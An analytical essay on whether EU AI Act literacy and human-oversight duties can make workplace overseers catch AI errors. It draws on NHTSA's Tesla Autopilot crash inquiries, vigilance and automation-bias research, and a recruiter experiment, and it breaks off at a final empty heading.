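# AI literacy training for workplace overseers: does the comparison with drivers of partly automated cars hold?

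## The car owner and the employee who oversees an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches over the system's work and can correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight for many of the AI uses it treats as risky, and links it to training. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI is a deployer, as is a hospital that reads scans with it. An overseer is the person a deployer assigns to oversee the system. AI literacy covers the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to know its risks. Supporters of AI literacy mandates expect it to help overseers catch more of a system's mistakes.

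Critics of the mandates doubt this and compare overseers with drivers of partly automated cars, who also oversee a machine. Carmakers tell these drivers to keep watching the road, but the drivers often don't. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how much an employee who oversees an AI system has in common with a car owner.

### What drivers must do, and what they have done

Level 2 driver assistance, on the scale set by the engineering body SAE International, steers, brakes and accelerates while the human driver must watch the road throughout. The driver does the rest of the task, which according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, includes spotting hazards and failures of the automation. Tesla sells two Level 2 systems. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and maintains its distance from the car in front, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) also obeys traffic signals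 and changes lanes. Tesla has said that both need "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed a long inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes. Investigators set aside about half, because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault or Autopilot had no part, and sorted the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had switched off the steering function by accident. At least 13 fatal crashes involved apparent misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives timings for the frontal crashes. For 109 of them, investigators could work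 out how long the hazard had been in view, and in 59 of those it was five seconds or more. Across 135 crashes, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had passed Autopilot's own checks on whether they were engaged.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and strengthened the warnings through a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars had received it. The regulator opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported at least 20 crashes in updated cars, and NHTSA's tests with the camera covered found no difference in when the warnings began. NHTSA has also opened two inquiries into FSD. One covers 3.2 million cars and the system's failure to notice, or to warn drivers,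 when glare or dust blinds its cameras. In March 2026 NHTSA raised this inquiry to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles* (2026). The other, open since October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) gave no outcome for either inquiry in September 2026, but reported that a congressman had written to the transport secretary about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas.

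Reports of deaths have continued. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a head-on collision in New Jersey that August, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three cases in November. "Engaged" does not necessarily mean that the system was in control at impact, because carmakers must report a fatal crash if the system was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by flooring the accelerator (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). The problem extends beyond Tesla. NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024. CBT News reported that neither driver tried to brake, though the NTSB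 also named alcohol in the probable cause of one of the crashes.

### Kinds of oversight and kinds of lapse

A Level 2 driver does continuous monitoring, which means watching a running system for rare faults that need a response within seconds or minutes. An operator in the control room of an automated chemical plant does the same. Many overseers of AI instead do case review, which means checking the system's outputs one at a time before they take effect. One example is a recruiter who reads each application that the software proposes to reject and can reinstate it.

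Researchers who study how people work with machines have named three ways in which both jobs go wrong. Vigilance decrement is a decline in how well people detect rare signals the longer they watch. A guard watching a wall of camera screens spots an intruder early in the shift but misses a similar one three hours later. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than is needed because it usually works. A pharmacist opens every packet from a new dispensing robot at first but, after a faultless year, opens almost none, although the robot can still make a dangerous mistake. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice, or on the lack of an alert, instead of checking the evidence oneself. Examples are a caseworker who stops a benefit because the software flagged fraud, although payslips in the file clear the claimant, and a radiologist who passes a scan because the software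 marked nothing on it.

These lapses overlap and can look identical from outside. The radiologist may have barely looked, or may have looked, had a doubt and deferred to the software. But the lapses call for different remedies. A break may restore the guard's attention, but it will do little for the pharmacist, whose checking lapsed over a year of good experience. Nobody can say with confidence which lapse affected the drivers in NHTSA's files, because a log of late braking looks the same for a tired driver and a trusting one. The NTSB's word "overreliance" suggests that complacency played a part, at least in the Ford crashes.

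### The critics' argument, and the usual reply

The critics argue that teaching workplace overseers about a machine's limits will not make their oversight effective. Drivers of Level 2 cars know they must watch the road, because the carmaker has told them so, but many stop watching anyway. The critics say overseers are in much the same position, with a machine that is usually right and little to do until it is wrong.

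The crash files support only a narrow claim about drivers, that some did nothing when they had a visible hazard ahead and seconds to respond. The files cannot be used to estimate how common inattention is, because they leave out every trip on which the driver was watching and stepped in. NHTSA did not have a dependable crash rate either, because Tesla's data links mostly pick up crashes in which airbags or similar devices fire, and only 18 percent of the crashes that US police report involve an airbag.

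It is also unclear how well informed these drivers were. They had been told to keep watching, but they may not have believed the reason, which was that the car might steer into a stationary lorry. NHTSA wrote of a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and thought that the name Autopilot might lead people to trust it too much, where other makers prefer words like "assist". If drivers crashed because they misunderstood the system, AI literacy training might have helped, since it is supposed to correct such misunderstandings. On the other hand, every uneventful trip teaches drivers to trust the car, and a short course has to compete with hundreds of those trips. Both points seem right. The road evidence shows that telling people is not enough, but we can learn little from it about training, because owners of these cars get a manual and on-screen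 messages rather than a course with an exam.

Those who reject the comparison usually argue that overseers work inside organisations, and that an employer has powers over its staff that a carmaker lacks over its customers. They do not dispute the claims about drivers.

| Power | An employer, with its overseers | A carmaker, with its customers |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Appoints some people and keeps others off the job | Sells to almost any buyer |
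| Train | Sets a course, pays for the hours, can insist on a pass | Supplies a manual and on-screen instructions |
| Schedule | Fixes shifts, breaks and caseloads | Has no say in when, how long or in what state people drive |
| Watch | Has supervisors, colleagues and work logs | Has sensors and perhaps a camera in the cabin |
| Test | Can slip known errors into the work and count the misses | Cannot stage a hazard on a public road |
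| Sanction | Can retrain, reassign or dismiss | Can suspend the feature |

Car owners face some control too. Tesla's recall remedy included suspending drivers from the steering function if they repeatedly failed to show that they were in charge. But these drivers were customers, and according to NHTSA's account, as quoted by the news site Teslarati, part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and the driver could readily reverse it. A sensible employer would not let a plant operator opt out of supervision.

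The car inquiries still offer employers two cautions. First, drivers passed Autopilot's engagement checks and crashed anyway, because the checks did not measure attention. An employer who counts clicks on an "approve" button may be making the same mistake. The second caution concerns design, which the table does not cover. When a driver corrected the steering by hand, Autopilot switched its steering function off, whereas the rival systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought that Tesla's arrangement could discourage drivers from taking part. A deployer has a similar problem if its AI software makes the overseer fill in forms for ten minutes after every override, and neither a better course nor stricter supervision removes that problem.

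### Rescuing training and rescuing oversight

People who give the usual reply tend to conflate two claims. The first is that employees, unlike drivers, will learn from a course and act on it, because their employer pays them to attend, tests them and notices if they forget. The second is that employers can make oversight work by means other than training, such as choosing attentive people, shortening shifts or checking on the overseers. Only one of the six powers in the table is training. If oversight works because of the other five, the critics are wrong to despair of human oversight but still right about AI literacy.

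An experiment could tell the claims apart. Suppose that a bank has four teams of loan reviewers and measures each team's catch rate, the share of the AI system's errors that the overseers find. It assigns reviewers to teams by lot. Team A carries on as before. Team B takes a course. Team C gets no course but has a lighter caseload, closer supervision and regular tests. Team D gets the course and the better conditions. Here are two sets of invented results, in errors caught out of every hundred:

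| | A: neither | B: course only | C: conditions only | D: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions do the work | 50 | 52 | 75 | 77 |
| Conditions make training work | 50 | 52 | 60 | 80 |

In the top row, the course adds two points whatever the working conditions, and nearly all the gain comes from better conditions. Oversight can then work, but training contributes roughly as little as its critics claim. In the bottom row, the course adds two points on its own and twenty alongside good conditions, so training is useful when the workplace supports it. A law that required only courses would add two points in either case. The bottom row is plausible, because a rested, well-supervised reviewer who does not know what a faulty credit score looks like will approve one, however carefully they check.

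To test the claim about training, researchers need to compare trained and untrained overseers who work under the same conditions, ideally some months after the course has ended. To test the claim about oversight, they need situations where training stays the same while caseloads, supervision or testing change. Comparing a well-run hospital with a badly run one can't test either claim, because the well-run one probably both trains and supervises its staff better. The choice of measure matters as much. A high score on a quiz after the course shows that people learned the material. The override rate, the share of all AI outputs that the overseer changes or rejects, can rise simply because a course has made people suspicious of all outputs, including good ones. The catch rate comes closest to measuring the law's aim, provided that somebody also counts the correct outputs that overseers wrongly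 reject.

### Reviewing cases is a different task

The two settings differ in time pressure as well as in employers' powers. A driver may have to react at once, but many AI overseers review cases that can wait while they think. The recruiter can reread the application, ask a colleague or return to it later. The long uneventful stretches that wear down a driver's attention therefore matter less for these overseers, though complacency and automation bias remain.

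Her job is harder in another respect. The hazards in NHTSA's frontal crashes, such as a vehicle across the road or a child stepping off a school bus, were ones that almost anybody watching the road would have recognised at a glance. An overseer can often look straight at an AI system's error in a file and not see it. The score may be wrong because the software misread a foreign qualification, and nothing on the screen shows this. Knowing how the system fails could plausibly help her catch more of these errors, but evidence from the road has almost no bearing on whether it does. This is a better reason than the employer's authority to hope that training will help, though it applies only to overseers whose difficulty is recognising errors.

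Some employees who oversee AI systems monitor them much as a driver monitors a partly automated car. They include people who supervise an automated production line or an AI agent that works through a long task by itself. Safety drivers, whom companies employ to supervise automated vehicles under test, do the driver's task as employees. Case review can also become more like driving. A reviewer with a quota of several hundred files a day has a few seconds for each, most of the files are fine, and the machine sets the pace.

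## What EU law requires of organisations that use AI

Employers can select, train and test their overseers, but they can also choose not to, so the usual reply to the critics is stronger if the law requires them to do so. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains two sets of duties that affect overseers. Nearly every organisation that uses AI must do something to support AI literacy, and those that use high-risk systems will also have to arrange human oversight. The high-risk category covers AI in certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

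The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It weakened the AI literacy duty and postponed the high-risk duties, but did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, the two main articles on oversight. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the Act that shows the old and new wording together.

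### Deployers who work alone

The Act's definition of a deployer, in Article 3(4), covers individuals as well as companies and public bodies. It excludes private use, so someone driving a partly automated car on a personal trip has no duties under the Act, but a self-employed translator who runs clients' contracts through an AI system does. She is also her own overseer, so most of an employer's powers are of little use to her. She can take a course or a break, but she can't appoint someone more attentive. Nor can she test herself by planting errors in her work, because she would know they were there. The usual reply assumes an organisation, so it covers fewer people than the Act does. Small firms have the same problem to a lesser degree.

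### The literacy duty before and after the amendment

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025. It binds deployers as well as providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market or into use under their own name. Until July 2026 both had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" in the same people. A new sentence makes clear that they need not guarantee a specific level of AI literacy in any individual. They must still consider what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect.

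Recital 8, one of the amendment's introductory paragraphs, gives the legislators' reasons for the change. Stakeholders had told them that a strict duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer. The recital also cites data showing an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises, and describes AI literacy as a strategic priority whether or not the law imposes sanctions. It makes no claim about whether training improves oversight.

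9am.works, a platform for freelancers, quotes a legal website's conclusion that a duty to achieve results became a duty to make an effort. This slightly overstates the change, because the words "to their best extent" in the old text already excused a deployer that tried hard and fell short. But the old text also included the word "sufficient", which gave authorities a standard for judging staff's knowledge, and the new text has no such standard. The November 2025 proposal would have weakened the duty further by entirely replacing the obligation on organisations with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final text keeps the obligation, and it also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply and the European Artificial Intelligence Board to recommend common objectives.

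### What counts as compliance, and who checks

The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, gives the most detailed official reading of Article 4. At a minimum, an organisation should make sure its people understand in general what AI is and which systems the organisation uses. It should also consider whether it develops AI or only uses it, and what staff need to know about the risks of each system, then base its measures on that analysis and on what people already know. Employees who write advertisements with ChatGPT, for instance, should learn that it can invent facts. People who check an AI system's work need skills specific to that system.

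The Commission says that asking staff to read the instructions for use may be "ineffective and insufficient". By that standard, the manual and on-screen messages that a car owner gets would often fall short. But the Commission also confirmed that employers do not have to measure employees' knowledge or obtain a certificate, and that an internal record of training or other guidance is enough. These answers interpret the old wording of the duty, which has since been weakened, so a deployer that satisfied them in 2025 should satisfy the duty now.

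The national market surveillance authorities that enforce product rules in each member state also enforce Article 4. 9am.works reports that the Commission updated its answers on 27 July 2026 and kept 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 26, but not for breaches of Article 4. Penalties for breaching Article 4 therefore depend on national law and may include fines, warnings or non-monetary measures.

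The rules differ when the deployer also built the system on its own general-purpose model, for example when employees of a chatbot company use the chatbot in their work. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises these cases, and the amendment lets it impose fines on the larger scale for a breach of any applicable provision, including Article 4.

The Commission thinks a penalty is more likely if someone can prove that an incident happened because staff lacked training or guidance. An employer that reads this will want proof that its staff attended a course. It has less reason to measure whether they catch more errors afterwards, because nobody is required to ask for that figure and a bad one could be embarrassing.

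### What the Act adds for high-risk systems

Article 14 is mainly a duty on providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
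- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Only the second item deals directly with a lapse by the overseer, and it covers awareness alone. A caseworker can know that people tend to defer to software and still do so repeatedly.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 14(5) also bars deployers from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. How much the second check helps depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 10 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly confirm about 1 of every 100 false matches (0.1 × 0.1). If both simply trust the software, they may confirm the same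 10, and the second reviewer adds nothing. The Act allows an exception for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate, and the police are among the most likely users of such systems.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must monitor how the system operates, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so far as they control them. Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures.

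The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Because technical standards and national authorities were late, legislators moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) describes the training and oversight duties for high-risk systems as still in force under the amended law. Those articles remain in the Act, but in October 2026 the softened Article 4 is the only one of these duties that binds deployers.

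Even after those dates, Article 26 will not cover many overseers. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were already on the market or in service only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in mid-2027 and does not change its design could still have no Article 26 duties in 2032. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

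The Act also leaves a gap for the jobs that most resemble driving. Only a few of its provisions apply to high-risk AI in products covered by Section B of Annex I, and Articles 4, 14 and 26 are not among them. Section B includes motor vehicles, so the Act will generally impose no oversight duty on a company that employs safety drivers for the automation they supervise. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B as well. The Commission must write equivalents of the design requirements, including Article 14, into the machinery rules by August 2028, but Article 26 is not on the list of articles to carry over. Other law, such as workplace safety rules, may still oblige these employers to train their staff.

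### The six powers, checked against the text

Those gaps aside, the table below compares the Act with the powers that employers have and carmakers lack. "Permitted" means the wording leaves room for a power or touches on it, and "omitted" means these articles contain nothing about it.

| Power | What the Act contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Overseers of high-risk systems must have the necessary competence (Article 26(2)) | Required |
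| Train | The same overseers must have the necessary training; for other AI, measures to support literacy (Article 4) | Required |
| Schedule | "Necessary support" might include enough time per case; deployers organise their own resources | Permitted |
| Watch | Deployers must monitor the system and keep its logs, but need not check the overseers | Permitted |
| Test | No provision | Omitted |
| Sanction | No provision | Omitted |

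The two powers that employers must use, selecting and training overseers, are the easiest to show on paper. A job description and a course record may satisfy an inspector about competence and training, but it is harder to document that staff are rested and that errors are counted honestly. The selection requirement is also weaker than it looks, because Article 26 does not set out how a deployer should establish that somebody is competent.

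Employers can still use the omitted powers under ordinary employment law, within limits. The Act's ban on AI that infers employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, could stop a bank from using webcams to detect boredom among its loan reviewers. The requirement that overseers have authority may also restrict sanctions. A reviewer has little authority to overrule the software if managers mark her down every time she does so.

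A provider's instructions could require deployers to do some things that the law otherwise only permits. Article 14(3) lets a provider identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer must then use the system according to the instructions. A provider could set a maximum number of cases per hour, or require regular tests in which known errors are planted in the normal flow of work. Few providers have much reason to do this, because such instructions make a product more expensive to use, and a rival product with fewer requirements would look cheaper.

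### No duty to measure the catch rate

Articles 4, 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not require deployers to measure how often their overseers catch the system's errors. The monitoring required by Article 26(5) covers the system's operation. Some deployers, including public bodies and those that use credit-scoring systems, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. That assessment must describe the planned human oversight, but it doesn't have to include evidence that the oversight works.

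A deployer could still learn something from documents that it must have anyway. Under Articles 13 and 15, the provider has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Every error that an overseer catches and corrects is an override, but an override may also reject a correct output. It follows that

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

Suppose a system gets 3 percent of loan files wrong and reviewers change 10 files out of 10,000. The system made about 300 errors, so the reviewers caught at most 10, or one in thirty. An inspector could work this out in a minute if the logs record overrides and the stated accuracy holds for the bank's customers. This calculation can reveal very poor oversight, but it can't confirm that oversight is good, because reviewers who changed 300 files might have caught every error or none. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of files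 independently or plant errors, and the Act requires neither.

In a brief for the think tank interface, Velasco and colleagues come closest to proposing such a test. They sort workers into three tiers: everyone in the organisation, people who use AI in their jobs, and people who operate or oversee high-risk systems. For the third tier they want a documented competence assessment, which the employer would review at least once a year or when the system changes. This would go beyond the Commission's advice and would identify a reviewer who doesn't know how a credit score can be wrong. It would be less useful for identifying one who knows this but has stopped checking, unless the assessment took place during ordinary work.

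They also found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or corporate, does what Article 4 requires. They argue that this is partly because companies mostly teach people to be productive with AI, while the law deals with how it fails. Courses also don't have to meet a minimum standard of quality, and researchers designed the validated literacy tests for students and the general public. For now they advise against certificates, which could become a box-ticking exercise. This is sensible, but it leaves an employer who wants to train its overseers well with little guidance.

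### The dispute over mandated oversight

Legal scholars disagree about whether laws should rely on human overseers at all. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to do what most of them expect. He thinks the policies also do harm, because a nominal human check helps governments defend their use of faulty or controversial algorithms. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and the public would then review the case. Under a rule like that, a deployer would almost certainly have to measure something close to the catch rate.

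Johann Laux accepts much of this diagnosis but still thinks oversight can be made to work. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he notes that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and that the AI Act deals with competence but gives little guidance on making oversight effective. He proposes borrowing from democratic government, which expects officials to be fallible and builds checks around them. An organisation would likewise expect its overseers to fail sometimes and arrange for others to notice. This is close to the usual reply, but Laux thinks institutions have to design these checks, while the reply tends to assume that employers already have them.

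Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the awareness requirement in Article 14 would be hard for an authority to enforce, and that a duty aimed at providers does not adequately address design and working context as causes of automation bias. They ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, and suggest that the technical standards under the Act should reflect current research on how people work with AI. The delay to those standards leaves time to do this.

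Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say that an effective overseer needs four things, which are enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Training mostly helps with access to the facts, and only partly, because even a well-trained reviewer can't see what the screen leaves out. Article 26 covers power by requiring that overseers have "authority", and the "support" it requires might include the time and rest that self-control depends on. An employer influences intentions mostly through whom it appoints and what it rewards, and Article 26 contains nothing on rewards.

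Green's evidence comes from government, where it is reasonable to make an agency defend its algorithm in public. His rule would be harder to extend to a private bank, and a strict version might block a system that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces, only because nobody had yet tested its overseers. But his central demand, evidence that the people assigned to catch errors do catch them, doesn't depend on a public hearing. A law could require banks to provide that evidence, but the present Act does not.

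## Lapses of attention and over-reliance in trained professionals

An employer who has to show that its overseers are competent will probably point to their qualifications. Unlike the Tesla owners in NHTSA's crash files, a radar operator or a recruiter has been trained for the job and is paid to do it. If only untrained people stopped paying attention, an employer could answer critics by appointing a professional. Researchers have looked for such lapses at work since the 1940s, first among people who watch a running system and later among people who review cases.

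### Watching a screen for rare signals

The study of vigilance began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force suspected that British radar operators were missing targets during long watches, some of which lasted eight hours. It asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He simulated a radar screen with the Clock Test, in which a pointer moved round a blank dial in small, regular steps and occasionally took a double step. Participants had to report every double step for up to two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first half hour, then declined more gradually for the rest of the session. Mackworth published the results in 1948.

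Anyone can learn in a minute to recognise a double step, so people didn't miss them for lack of knowledge. Mackworth found that people did better if they worked for shorter periods, took breaks or got feedback on their performance. Amphetamines also helped for a while. An employer can arrange shorter monitoring periods, breaks and feedback in a control room.

The size of the decline depends on the display. In a later simulation of an automated air traffic control screen, 48 men in three groups spent two hours watching 4, 8 or 16 targets. The groups with 4 or 8 targets showed no decline. The group with 16 took longer and longer to respond to signals, mostly because very slow responses became more common. All three groups had the same time on watch and ten signals to find every half hour, so neither factor can account for the difference.

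Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, argues that vigilance experiments partly create the decline in attention they measure. Someone else requires the observer to keep watching a poor display, and the observer adapts by paying less attention. Hancock therefore blames the designers of the work and compares the decline to an illness caused by a doctor. He wants employers and engineers to design jobs that don't need enforced monitoring.

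His argument reinterprets earlier findings. A guard who must watch thirty screens still has lapses, but the explanation for them affects the choice of remedy. If people attend less because the job gives them almost nothing to do, teaching them about the dangers of inattention doesn't remove the cause.

### Complacency in the cockpit

Research on complacency started in aviation, with trained pilots. In the 1970s, analysts of US air incident reports were already using the word for crews who assumed without checking that all was well. For a long time, most of the evidence came from such reports, which can't establish how often a crew that trusted its instruments would have missed a fault.

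The first experimental evidence came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to notice. Its reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

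After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. This happened whether the constant level was high or low, so people relaxing because a machine is very good doesn't fully explain the result. Steadiness seems to have mattered too. Changes in a routine's behavior give people a reason to look again, and without them people can settle into a habit of rarely looking.

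Parasuraman and colleagues also gave people the monitoring task alone. These people found the failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from competition for attention, as people with three tasks neglected the one that the machine appeared to be doing.

This complicates the comparison with drivers, because a Level 2 driver officially has only the road to watch. In practice many drivers take on a second task, such as reading a phone, and the carmaker has limited means of preventing it. Workplace overseers often get their second task from the employer. A nurse who must watch an automated patient monitor while admitting new patients is in a similar position to the people in the simulation. Her employer could remove the other duties but would have to pay somebody else to do them.

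Mackworth's observers watched for a tiny movement for up to two hours, while the flight simulation ran for half an hour at a time, so the good performance on the single task doesn't necessarily contradict his results. Giving an overseer only one task protects against over-reliance, but their attention can still lapse during a long enough shift.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They wrote that it affects both experts and novices and "cannot be overcome with simple practice". They also found automation bias in both groups, in teams as well as individuals, and wrote that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

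The review's conclusion gives critics of AI literacy mandates less support than it seems to. Experts can be susceptible without being as susceptible as novices. "Simple practice" means doing the task more often, which gives people no reason to change how they do it. "Cannot be prevented" leaves open that a course might reduce the number of errors without ending them, which would still be useful to an employer. The reviewers could judge only the kinds of training that researchers had tried by 2010, largely in simulated cockpits and control rooms and before most of today's AI systems existed.

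Even on this cautious reading, Parasuraman and Manzey's review rules out the idea that professional status is enough to prevent lapses of attention and over-reliance. It also casts doubt on Article 14's use of awareness of automation bias as a safeguard, since instructions provide roughly the same awareness.

### Recruiters and the better machine

The workplace overseers the Act is concerned with mostly review cases, and the most detailed evidence about professionals doing that kind of work comes from hiring. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked whether recruiters would work less carefully if their AI was better, and began with a mathematical model of the choice they face.

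In the model, a machine sends the reviewer a signal about whether a candidate is good. She can accept what the signal suggests, or she can check the file herself. Checking always gives the right answer but has a cost, C, measured against a value of 1 for a correct decision and assumed to be less than one half. Let P be the probability that the candidate is good, given the machine's signal. She checks only if

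C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C

and otherwise she follows the machine, because the chance that it is wrong is too small to justify the trouble.

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to an overseer, and checking a file reduces that by 0.1. If she is 80 percent sure of a machine's advice on every file, accepting it is worth 0.8 on average and checking is worth 0.9, so she checks every file and makes no mistakes. With a better machine, she is 95 percent sure. Accepting is now worth 0.95, so she stops checking and gets five files in every hundred wrong. With a flawless machine, she would again make no mistakes. Joint accuracy is therefore highest when the machine is either perfect or poor enough that she checks every file, and lower in between.

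The reviewer in this model understands how accurate the machine is and concludes, correctly from her own point of view, that checking isn't worth the effort, so neither fatigue nor ignorance explains her failure to check. Dell'Acqua also proves that a reviewer who underestimates the machine makes fewer mistakes, because she checks more often. An AI literacy course that corrected her opinion would therefore make her oversight worse. An employer would do better to make checking easier or raise the reward for being right.

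The proof assumes that checking always gives the right answer. If reviewers often get files wrong even when they try, a reviewer who mistrusts a good machine will replace some of its correct answers with her own errors. The experiment shows that this can matter a great deal.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters, all with at least a year's experience, through a website for freelancers. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew each person's mathematical ability. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, which were right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always.

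The recruiters learned more about their AI than many employees learn about the systems they oversee. Their instructions gave the system's accuracy and, for the two imperfect systems, warned that mistakes occurred with candidates who were close calls. Before the 32 applications that counted, they judged four without AI and eight with it, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They were paid their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

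After leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, he analysed 5,184 decisions. The figures below combine his average for recruiters without AI with his estimated differences for the other groups.

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
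| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker of the two imperfect systems spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than recruiters with the stronger one and followed the system much less often, which fits the model. The effect on accuracy is less certain. The two groups differed by one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point measure that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker system scored higher, but the difference was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after allowing for experience and initial accuracy). Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance, but the headline claim that better AI made people less accurate depends on the ten-point measure.

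Popular accounts have overstated the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The experiment does not support the comparison with no AI. Recruiters with the 85 percent system were right slightly more often than recruiters without AI, though the difference was too small to be sure of. They also spent almost as long on each application as those without AI. "Falling asleep" in this experiment means not putting in the extra effort that the weaker system prompted.

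The table also shows that the professionals in this experiment relied on a good system too little, as well as checking it too little. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85 percent system without reading any applications would have been right 85 percent of the time. The recruiters who used their own judgement were right 74 percent of the time. Those whose system was always right, and who had read that it was correct in more than 99 percent of cases, still rejected about 15 percent of its recommendations.

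This makes one of the paper's further analyses hard to accept. Dell'Acqua estimated that following the AI more often lowered accuracy among recruiters who had either of the imperfect systems. His method assumes that the system's quality affects accuracy only by changing how often people follow it, but a better system also gives better advice to those who follow it. The estimates were also imprecise, and the one for correct decisions was indistinguishable from zero.

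Experience did not solve the problem. The 72 percent of recruiters who described themselves as experienced gained more from the weaker system than inexperienced recruiters did, but less from the two stronger ones. Dell'Acqua suggests that they were more inclined to think for themselves, which helped when the system was often wrong and hurt when it was always right. The groups are small and the estimates overlap, so this pattern is plausible but not established.

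The recruiters did not seem to tire either. Their accuracy was about the same in the second half of the 32 applications as in the first, although those with the weaker system worked faster in the second half. But at 20 or 30 seconds each, the 32 applications took only 11 to 16 minutes. A recruiter who does this all day for a year has much more time to get into the habit of approving. Also, nobody in the experiment had a manager or colleagues watching.

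### How to read an override rate

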